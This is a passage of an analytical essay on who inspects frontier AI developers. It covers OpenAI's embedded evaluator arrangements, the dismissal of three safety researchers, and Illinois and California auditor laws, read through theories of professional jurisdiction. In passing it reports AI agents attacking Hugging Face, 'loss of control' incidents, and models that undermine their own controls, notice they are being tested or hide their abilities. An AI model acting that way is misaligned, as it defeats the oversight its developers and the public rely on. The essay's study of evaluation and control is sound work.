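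### The promises of September

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that month calling for slower development of advanced models and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. On 12 September Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. He promised evaluators "employee-like access", a phrase critics later quoted back at him.

Ten days later OpenAI set out four areas it wanted assessors to test and seven principles it wanted them to follow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, notes that one principle was to allow time to fix faults before publication. Security researchers commonly give companies this time because attackers can exploit published flaws. But organizations under inspection do not usually write the principles their inspectors follow.

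More than 200 researchers and evaluators proposed their own terms in a letter the same month. They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control over their reports and to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. They also said developers should admit several evaluation groups and give all of them the same access as the developers' own safety employees. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of a United Nations scientific panel on AI.

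On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The agreement has four layers of control, according to National Law Review. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should read both sets of reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

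The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It does not define independence, specify what training an auditor needs, or require anyone to publish a report. In Abbott's terms, it recognises a task without assigning it to any group. "Auditor or evaluator" could equally mean METR or a large consultancy such as Accenture, which has thousands of staff and long experience of reporting to boards.

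Unlike Beard and Meyer, the evaluators had public support from the companies they hoped to inspect, which is one reason they were recognized so quickly. The companies had good reasons to want inspectors, including worried employees and a public that had read about the Hugging Face attack. But they could also decide how much inspection their own promises required.

### What OpenAI let them see

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced arrangements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the arrangements to the White House accord, and that California had just sued the company over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control".

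Apollo Research has one of the largest roles. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to work within OpenAI for four months, looking for models that undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will investigate whether training encourages this behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it.

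METR is studying OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that would let METR choose its own priorities, but only within the access OpenAI agrees to. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October. METR had wanted the kind of access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have.

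Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to debug models and improve alignment. Mowshowitz seems right that this resembles contract work. Goodfire also plans to publish some of its findings, but its main job is to help a client with its product.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its access in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff may use a handful of models, read their raw reasoning and review some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. OpenAI pays no fee but provides computing power, devices and desks. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

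One of the main limits on outside evaluators is whom they can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, noted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Abbott's experience at Manteno suggests why talking to staff matters, since an inspector who read only the signed orders there would have wrongly concluded that the doctors ran the wards.

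OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors may ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also worries about secrets. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, developers fear that evaluators who work inside one company could carry its methods to a rival. This fear is reasonable, since METR has worked with several competing developers.

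Outside evaluators' publication rights have improved since the summer. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's monitoring system, and they found several flaws. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not reveal what OpenAI had removed. Under the November terms, Apollo and Transluce may say when redactions affected their conclusions, and OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

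Transluce is still not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings. This is a serious restriction because the incident that halted OpenAI's training in September involved an unreleased research model, and outsiders have no other way to examine such models.

By the standard of the September letter, OpenAI has admitted several groups and given up much editorial control, but it has not granted equal access. The evaluators have a limited right to diagnose problems and no control over treatment. After the summer pilot, OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood noted that they had not checked the repairs. In Abbott's terms this is an advisory settlement, although these advisers have the right to explain their limits in public,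 which OpenAI's well-being council lacked.

### Three dismissals

Soon after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR.

In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says a manager told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed OpenAI had fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

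Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang warned that anyone at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information. In its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company referred to a thorough investigation and a breach of trust beyond anything the researchers had described, and insisted that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It declined to go into detail, saying it generally keeps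 individual employment matters private. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

In both accounts, contact with outside evaluators played a part in the affair, but the accounts differ on whether it was misconduct. Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing what the researchers shared. The lack of a written reason makes OpenAI's case harder to assess, but a company can have good grounds for a dismissal and still follow legal advice to say little about it.

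The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to withdraw from METR, but it did not. METR and Redwood published the results of the summer pilot on 22 October, and METR was among the four assessors named in November. Korbak then argued that Altman's promise of employee-like access had been an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. His argument is the stronger one, since Transluce's own description of its access supports it. Balesni had also reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If so, evaluators could learn less at OpenAI under the same contracts.

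Korbak and the METR staff had similar skills and were working on the same question for different employers. A hospital doctor who phones an outside specialist about a difficult case is in a similar position, but medicine has its own rules about what the two may tell each other. AI safety researchers have no such rules, so OpenAI's policies determined how much Korbak and the METR staff could confide in each other. A professional code might have protected Korbak, or it might have shown that he had gone too far.

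### Eyal's alternative to jurisdiction

Abbott would ask who controls the investigation of a dangerous model. In *For a Sociology of Expertise* (2013), the sociologist Gil Eyal asks instead what has to be in place before anyone can do such work. He distinguishes experts, the people who claim a task, from expertise, the network of people, tools, concepts and institutions that makes the task possible.

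Eyal studied the rise in autism diagnoses, which he traced partly to the closing of large institutions for people with intellectual disabilities. Children whom doctors might once have sent away now stayed at home, and their parents needed help. Parents and sympathetic researchers then built new ways of recognising and treating autism. Bernard Rimland, a psychologist with an autistic son, circulated a checklist that parents could complete, and behavioural therapists taught parents to carry out treatment. Because the parents gained no licence and psychiatrists kept theirs, a historian of jurisdictions could easily miss how much had changed.

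This describes the Hugging Face investigation well. Besides the three visitors, the investigation needed OpenAI's records, AI agents to search them, and an employee who could explain what the records meant. When Korbak left, METR lost a useful contact, although its formal position stayed the same.

The two theories also have different implications for sharing tools. Abbott treats assimilation, in which outsiders learn an occupation's methods, as a threat to the occupation, while Eyal argues that a network can grow stronger by sharing its methods. OpenAI lists METR's measure of task length among the outside evaluations of GPT-5, and Transluce gives away some of its software. If Eyal is right, METR and Transluce gain influence each time a developer adopts their methods, even if they never win a monopoly.

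Yet OpenAI owns the models, the records and the building, and it can remove any other member from the network. Eyal's approach explains how three visitors could learn as much as they did in six days. Abbott's questions about control better explain why evaluators could publish only a summary of what they found in the summer pilot. This case needs both kinds of analysis, and Eyal did not claim that one could replace the other.

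### A profession in formation

An earlier attempt to organise AI auditors began in December 2023, when a group of academics and auditors founded the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. According to Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023), it planned a code of conduct, training courses and eventually certificates. Abbott would have recognised these as steps towards becoming a profession. The founders were concerned with algorithms that screen job applicants or health insurance claims as much as with frontier models, and they held that an auditor should have no financial ties to the company it audits. By that standard, Faculty could not audit Anthropic while Anthropic was paying it.

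Frontier evaluators have their own body, the AI Evaluator Forum, whose chair, Conrad Stosz, is also Transluce's head of governance. The Forum has published a standard for evaluators' working conditions, which Transluce will use to report on its stay at OpenAI. The standard is more useful than a certificate because it addresses the evaluators' main weakness, but it doesn't show whether their conclusions are sound.

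Evaluators' knowledge is less settled than their public standing suggests. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that results are very hard to generalize beyond the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said of tests that involve many agents, "It's a mess." In policy guidelines, the Center for Democracy and Technology and its collaborators call for specialists in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity and physical safety, and for scrutiny of a company's incentives. No single occupation has all these skills, so if evaluators become a profession, it will probably be a federation of specialties, like engineering.

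Navaie (2026) tries to define good evidence for such a field in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Most AI research shows that a system can do something, but safety research has to show that a system will not do something, even when someone is trying to make it. The 0.1 per cent of cases in which a system fails are therefore more informative than its score of 99.9 per cent. Navaie proposes eight principles for documenting and checking safety claims, including independent verification.

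He examined ten alignment papers to see how far current practice falls short, and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. The sample is tiny, and he classified the papers himself. His confidence interval extends to 27.8 per cent, so up to that share of papers might cite such a check. The sample also contained only research papers, not evaluators' reports on companies. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations, so researchers were often open about doubts that nobody else had tested.

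By Abbott's reasoning, a shared standard of proof would help evaluators more than a code of ethics, because it would be knowledge they could apply to any developer's claims. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could decide how much evidence was enough for the novel-weapons threshold because no outside group had an agreed answer. Navaie's principles are still one researcher's proposal rather than an agreed standard. He has tried the scoring system on eight papers, and he says that meeting the standard would not certify any AI system as safe. He also expects a laboratory to be at a disadvantage if it is the only one to adopt the principles, and evaluators cannot make its rivals do the same.

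## State laws on who may audit AI developers

A legislature can make rival developers accept the same standard of proof, which no evaluator can do. In 2026 Illinois passed a law that will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California passed two laws about auditors. One requires anyone who audits AI for compliance with state law to register, and from 1 January 2029 it bars anyone unregistered from offering, selling or conducting such audits.

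AI risk work therefore now has some formal gatekeeping. An outsider who checks a developer's compliance without registering will break the law, though an engineer who tests a model, a psychiatrist who marks its answers and an executive who approves its release will still need no permission from the state. In Abbott's terms, these statutes belong to the legal arena. Legislators may reserve a task for a particular occupation, or create the work and leave several occupations to compete for it.

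### Illinois requires an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. The law otherwise resembles those of California and New York, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that only Illinois requires an independent audit.

The Illinois law, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies this requirement to "large frontier developers", which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how the company sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards and manages the risks of models it uses only internally. The framework covers catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

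The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible for those controls. An auditor at OpenAI would therefore have to ask what the head of safety systems can actually decide, which the company has not made clear in its public statements.

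The developer must also let auditors see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, which is a right that evaluators have lacked. It may still require auditors to read the materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The Act is much less specific about who the auditor should be. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the findings. There is no examination, licence or register, and no board that could expel a bad auditor.

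Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

### California registers auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates the compulsory register. It defines a covered audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). If OpenAI hired a firm to check whether it had followed the safety framework that California already makes it publish, that would be a covered audit. A virologist grading a model's answers for Anthropic would probably not be conducting one, because she is measuring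 what the model can do rather than whether the company obeys the law.

Legislators presumably meant the ban to apply only to outside auditors, since no employee of a developer could meet the law's independence rules. Read literally, though, the ban might also cover a developer's own compliance staff, because it applies to any "person" who conducts a covered audit.

To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and gives the state's Government Operations Agency its business details, any certifications it holds and a list of the California laws it audits against. It must also supply a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information with a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

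Registered auditors have duties resembling a professional code. They may not audit their own work, and nobody may negotiate for a job with the developer while auditing it. Anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while employed by the developer must wait 12 months before joining the audit team. Auditors must keep their records for ten years and state in every report what they could not examine. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped that rule.

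This is registration rather than licensure, because the agency does not assess applicants' competence before registering them. AB 1405 sets no examination, degree or minimum experience. It requires an audit team to have the necessary skills collectively, but the agency would most likely not check this until someone complained. It can then remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

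However, registration is closer to a licence than its name suggests. Both keep outsiders from doing the work, and the agency may add standards of competence by regulation. If it added an examination, registration would differ little from a licence.

### A second, voluntary tier

California's other law, SB 813, lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organisations. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to publish its criteria by January 2028. Applicants will have to show expertise in assessing AI risks and disclose the measures and methods they propose to use. The agency can suspend or end a designation for reasons including conflicts of interest, incompetence and poor cybersecurity.

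Before designating an auditor, the state must judge the auditor's expertise, as it would for a licence, but auditors can work without the designation. The compulsory register requires no such judgement. California has thus separated the two functions of a licence, which are to vouch for some practitioners and to exclude the rest.

Neither law requires a developer to buy an audit, and SB 813 states this explicitly. SB 813 encourages audits mainly through a clause about lawsuits. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A law firm's summary published by Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also help the plaintiff if it found a fault that the company then ignored.

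Illinois has therefore created demand for audits without establishing who is qualified to do them. California restricts who may do audits, though it has created little demand for them. In practice, California's restrictions may also cover audits done for Illinois, because the Illinois requirements closely follow California's. A single review of a developer's controls could easily serve both states, and the auditor would then need to register in California.

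### A late test

A hypothetical case illustrates how much of the work these laws assign to the auditor. In 2029, an accounting firm with two evaluators under contract audits a developer for both states. In its framework, the developer promises to finish testing a model's hacking skills before employees use it widely. Employees began using a new model on 3 March, but the tests did not finish until 17 March. The model scored below the company's threshold, and nothing went wrong.

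For the diagnosis, the lead auditor collects dates, approvals and meeting minutes, which support classifying what happened as a deviation from the framework. The evaluators might prefer to read what the model did during those two weeks and check whether it had recognised that it was being tested. They could conclude that the real problem is an unreliable test. The Illinois Act requires the first diagnosis. The second would enter the report only if the company had promised a reliable test in its framework, or if the lead auditor considered the unreliable test a weakness in the company's controls.

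The auditor then has to infer whether the deviation is material and whether the company has nevertheless "substantially complied". The Act defines neither term. The lead auditor might consider how many employees used the model and whether a manager approved an exception. It is harder to infer whether the model could have attacked another company in those two weeks. The evaluators are better qualified to make that inference, but the Act does not clearly require it.

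The auditor can only advise on treatment, and neither California nor Illinois law lets them withdraw a model. The auditor might recommend software that prevents employees from opening a model until someone has recorded its test results. In California, the audit report would have to describe a reasonable remedy where one was appropriate. The developer decides whether to adopt the auditor's recommendations, and the Illinois attorney general decides whether to seek a penalty.

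An auditor might have given the developer a clean report if it had run a poor test on time. An auditor could also do little with an unpublished standard like the one OpenAI applied to GPT-6.1 Astra. The law thus gives auditors a secure role in diagnosing non-compliance but leaves diagnosing danger mostly to the developer.

### Accountants, evaluators and standards bodies

In an article in The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski ask who will perform the Illinois audits. They co-founded an AI assurance company, so they have an interest in the answer. They think that the large accounting firms already know how to audit an organisation against stated controls, and that the specialist evaluators know the technology but mostly test models rather than certify compliance. Standards bodies supply methods but do not do audits.

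Accountants have the better legal position. Both Illinois's audit and California's covered audit involve examining internal controls, an idea that accountants have long used to check how companies handle money. Because the idea is abstract, accountants can apply it to how companies handle AI models without first becoming experts on models.

AB 1405 also explicitly favours accountants. A licensed accountant who follows the profession's own code and standards automatically meets the law's requirements on independence and, if the report covers the required subjects, on the report's contents. The agency must refer any violation to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures. Earlier versions of the bill contained no such arrangement. The accountants' code has demanding rules, but no association of evaluators received similar recognition.

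The independence rules could cause more trouble for evaluators. The Illinois Act forbids financial interests, so the Malackowskis overstate it when they say it forbids the research relationships many evaluators have with developers. But it may be hard to tell what counts as a financial interest. METR took no fee for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, yet The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Nobody has yet decided whether that kind of help counts.

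California's ban on auditing one's own work may matter more. An evaluator that designs a safety test for OpenAI could not later audit OpenAI's use of that test. Eyal's theory suggests that evaluators gain influence when developers adopt their methods, but this rule may limit an evaluator's right to audit a developer it has built a method for.

A likely settlement is that accounting firms sign the reports and evaluators do the technical parts under contract. The Illinois competence rule almost describes this arrangement, since a firm can satisfy it partly by having hired the right people before. Accounting firms once entered legal work by hiring lawyers, but the lawyers' own rules stopped the firms from going further. Evaluators have no such rules, but their scarcity helps them, because developers already want more of their time than they can give.

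The first Illinois reports will test this expectation. Each must include the lead auditor's signature and list the people involved, so readers can see which occupation is in charge if the names are not redacted. If evaluators sign most of the reports, that would be evidence against the idea that accountants' legal position gives them the work.

Standards bodies could gain influence without conducting audits. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets competence and procedural requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against it. A state that adopted these requirements would give the people who write standards something like intellectual control, while accountants and certification firms carried out the audits.

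SB 813 directs the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable and to accept similar reports that meet its own requirements. Mondaq mentions ISO 42001 and SOC 2, an accountant's report on a company's controls, as work that might count, though not automatically. A management certificate such as ISO 42001 shows that a company has a process for testing its models, but it is weak evidence that the tests would catch a model hiding its abilities.

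Smaller AI-audit firms also want a role. BABL AI reports that its chief executive, Shea Brown, testified in favour of AB 1405 while also representing the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, which he helped to found. A public register would list firms like his alongside the large accounting firms. They would not have to work on frontier models to be listed, because the law covers compliance audits of any AI system.

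### The customer who pays

The developer chooses and pays its auditor in both states. The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crash. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate each bundle. If the agency's analyst thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. Many risky bundles received top ratings.

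The government had certified the rating agencies, just as California will designate verification organisations. Scholl argues that certification did not help, because a strict agency lost customers immediately, while any penalty for a bad rating came years later and was never large enough to threaten the firm. He expects AI auditors to do the minimum the state requires and to compete on speed and price.

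Customers may not restrain them either. Someone buying a building wants it to be safe from fire, so they have reason to value strict inspection. But Scholl thinks some buyers of AI might prefer a developer with a lenient auditor, since strangers would bear much of the harm from a catastrophe.

Scholl was answering Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an AI governance non-profit. In Scholl's account of Freedman's plan, the government would define safety outcomes and license private organisations to verify them. Developers who chose to join would gain some protection from lawsuits, and an organisation that failed to secure the outcomes could lose its licence. Freedman argued that this would separate the technical part of regulation from the political part and "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Competing verifiers would also have a reason to improve the science of measuring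 safety, which a single government laboratory might lack.

Scholl replies that the evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept them out of politics. This is a good objection to the word "insulate", though it does not show that a state agency would do better. An agency that tested models itself would be even closer to politics.

His comparison with the rating agencies is harder to answer, but it doesn't apply equally to the three laws. Banks needed a rating to sell their securities. SB 813 offers developers much less in return for an audit, so they have less reason to shop for a lenient auditor. Illinois developers must have an audit every year, and the Act does not stop them from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one. Its ban on fees that depend on the result would not help much, since an auditor could still be lenient to avoid losing next year's contract.

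One remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own auditors. Scholl says that random assignment was among the solutions people discussed for credit ratings, but that it would remove the competition on which Freedman's plan relies. A state could keep auditors competing by giving more assignments to those who had found the most serious faults, but it would then need its own experts to decide which faults were serious.

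### What the governor's experts recommended

On 18 September, nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order asking for stronger measures. It made several deadlines earlier, including the one for opening the auditor register, which the statute had set at 2029. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the new date. The order also convened experts to consider placing verification organisations inside developers' offices, having those organisations check developers' risk assessments, and building a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

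The state released the resulting 85-page report in Washington on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists four advisers: the law and AI scholar Gillian Hadfield, the governance scholars Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, and the former technology executive Jason Goldman. The advisers recommend compulsory independent testing during a model's training, development and deployment. The state would set the basic standards and could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

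The report's proposals would also turn the voluntary designation into a licence. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would license verification organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical skill. It would also consider assigning auditors to developers itself. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The experts had evidently heard this complaint, which Scholl also makes.

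Another recommendation is to fund a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. The surcharge would be a small tax on developers if audits were compulsory, but it would discourage them from buying audits if audits remained voluntary.

The proposed licence would cover far more of the work than California's current definition of a covered audit. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed organisations would turn the state's standards into tests, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. They would therefore help diagnose danger as well as non-compliance. State officials would control treatment, and could order a developer to halt a model if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could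 challenge it in court.

These recommendations are not binding unless the legislature adopts them. If it did, licensed evaluators would have a much stronger jurisdictional claim than they have now, but as advisers to the state instead of the developer. The developer would lose some control over treatment to the government rather than to a profession.

### Licensing the engineers instead

Outside auditors usually arrive after engineers have made the important choices, so the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma would regulate the engineers. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) she proposes requiring engineers to have a licence to build commercial AI products. The profession would develop technical standards for different uses of AI and discipline members who violated them. She argues that engineers now act for companies that put profit first, and that a professional duty to the public would give them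 grounds to refuse.

Abbott's theory gives some reason for doubt. So do the cases of Boeing's engineers and OpenAI's psychiatrists, whose professional standing did not let them overrule the companies.

But those psychiatrists were licensed to treat patients, while Sharma's licence would cover building the product. If a company could not lawfully sell a model without a licensed engineer's approval, an engineer's refusal would be expensive. Sharma's plan would thus give engineers an advantage that company lawyers already have, though this advantage would depend less on the licence than on a rule requiring a signature.

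Such a signature would be hard to assign because hundreds of people contribute to a frontier model, and no one engineer can vouch for all of its behaviour. A company might also choose the licensed engineer most willing to sign, much as banks chose lenient rating agencies.

Others object that the field is not ready. In 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, opposed licensing software engineers as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. American engineering boards later introduced a licensing examination in software, but ended it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. The low number suggests that few programmers saw much value in the credential. It does not show that a compulsory licence would fail, because the number was low partly because most programmers did not need a licence.

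The objection is stronger for AI safety, where researchers still disagree about what counts as good evidence. An examination would have to treat one side's answers as correct. It might also exclude the biologists and physicists who now enter the field easily, and AI risk work would then lose one of the advantages Abbott saw in federated professions. Licensing auditors has some of the same risks, but it would affect far fewer people and leave research open to anyone.

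### Why politicians and companies want auditors

In "Linked Ecologies" (2005), Abbott treated legislators as having their own ambitions. Politicians compete for office and credit, universities for students and prestige, and professions for work. He called each competition an ecology. A profession is most likely to win a legal right when the same measure also helps someone succeed in politics. Abbott called a measure that brings rewards in both ecologies a "hinge", and the two sides can support it for quite different reasons.

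Auditing AI is a good candidate for a hinge. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) describes the governor as a likely presidential contender with a mixed record on AI regulation, including the veto of an earlier safety bill. He presented his experts' report in Washington and contrasted it with President Trump's reliance on companies to police themselves. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 the first law of its kind and says that Washington is "unable or unwilling" to act. Neither Newsom nor McNerney needs to care whether an accountant or an evaluator does the work. A hinge doesn't require cynicism, and both may well be sincere about the danger.

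People from universities and companies also contributed, and few of those involved were auditors. Scholl notes that Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had described a similar system of private regulators in 2023. The idea became a bill, SB 813, which Freedman's non-profit, Fathom, sponsored, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. Hadfield then advised the state on the November report, which proposed a stronger version of the system.

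Companies had their own reasons, which the bill's history shows most clearly. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes the first version, which would have let private bodies certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. That presumption would have been very valuable to developers. Legislators removed it, and the only legal benefit left is the clause that makes an audit "relevant".

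OpenAI still welcomed the final laws as a step in the right direction. CIO Dive reports that the company would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments. One national rule would be simpler for a developer than several state rules, and it would bind competitors equally. The Malackowskis say that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law. Their support may reflect concern about safety, but the largest companies can also afford an annual audit more easily than a smaller rival that has just passed the revenue threshold.

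Industry has not always been so welcoming. In 2025 California legislators dropped a frontier AI bill's requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, to meet opponents' objections, according to another California State Assembly analysis. Industry associations including TechCA opposed AB 1405 the same year, according to a California State Senate committee analysis.

The summer's incidents made audits more attractive to politicians, but they don't fully explain the change. Pritzker signed the Illinois law a few days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Legislators already had enough support for a compulsory audit without the kind of dramatic disturbance that often opens Abbott's histories.

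A right that depends on politicians' interests can weaken when those interests change. Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on the recommendations, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Auditors' interests will matter more once the agency starts writing its criteria. SB 813 requires it to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Accountants have no guaranteed seat in these groups, although the agency must consider their standards. If the criteria mostly concern documents and controls, an accounting firm could qualify by hiring a few specialists. If applicants must show they can find a hidden fault in a model, accountants would depend on evaluators much more than the reverse.

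## When AI systems do the safety research

The Illinois and California laws are written as if people will do the checking. Abbott similarly thought that the serious competitors for expert work were other occupations or organisations, and that machines mattered much less. By 2026, however, AI agents were devising ways to make models safer, running the experiments and writing up the results. An agent cannot found an association or petition a legislature, so if agents take over part of the safety researchers' work, some group of people will still gain the control that the researchers lose, though that group may not be a profession.

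### Expertise in things

In his lecture to the librarians, Abbott said that expertise can reside in people, in things or in organisations. Things have held expertise for a long time. People have used legal forms for centuries to avoid paying a lawyer, and calculating machines have replaced human workers since the late nineteenth century. Abbott called such things commodities and said they had never seriously threatened the professions because they took only the most routine work and could not change or reproduce themselves. A printed will, for example, cannot correct itself when the law changes. Experts also often controlled the commodities, as lawyers control their own system of citations.

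Abbott was more worried about organisations. A large architectural firm can handle everything from a simple drawing to a skyscraper that no individual could design. Outsiders often control such organisations, and organisations that own expensive equipment have to follow commercial as well as professional rules. An AI model is a thing in Abbott's sense, but the company that owns it is an organisation of this kind.

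Machines take over routine inference first because it is the easiest part of professional work to write down as rules. Carrigan, in *Generative AI, the threat of automation and the treatment/diagnosis link*, quotes Abbott's warning that too fixed a link between diagnosis and treatment may lead to "demands for delegation, or deprofessionalisation". A profession can protect itself by delegating the technique to assistants before others demand it, while keeping the abstract knowledge behind it. By keeping that knowledge, the profession also keeps the right to say which cases the technique suits and when it has failed.

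English cancer centres have recently delegated a task to machines in this way. Before radiotherapy, staff outline the healthy organs near a tumour on a scan so the beam can avoid them. For *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*, Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 people who do or oversee this work at five centres where AI tools now draw the first version. One clinical scientist said the outlines used to take half an hour to two hours per patient, and that the tool takes five or ten minutes. The staff were delighted. They had given up a tedious task and kept their authority, because an oncologist still approves the outlines. Baeza and colleagues call this a "partial discard".

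Staff accepted the tool more easily because its mistakes were crude. One radiographer had seen it swap left and right when a patient lay face down, and draw the top of the thigh bone outside the body. Anyone who can outline organs by hand will notice such an error, which is why staff still want trainees to learn the manual method. The study relied on what staff said and did not measure how often they approved a bad outline. But it suggests that successful delegation needs an expert who can quickly recognise a bad result and has the authority to reject it.

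A profession's existing control also affects who gets the new work that a technology creates. Sako, Qian and Attolini (2022), in *Future of professional work*, examined British and American job advertisements from 2014 to 2020 to see who was expected to have digital skills in legal work. The advertisements supported their prediction that lawyers or their paralegals would do the digital tasks where lawyers guarded their work closely, and that elsewhere lawyers would share these tasks with data scientists as equals. Safety researchers in AI companies have no legal protection for their work, so they would probably share the running of research agents with other engineers from the start.

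### The search for better training methods

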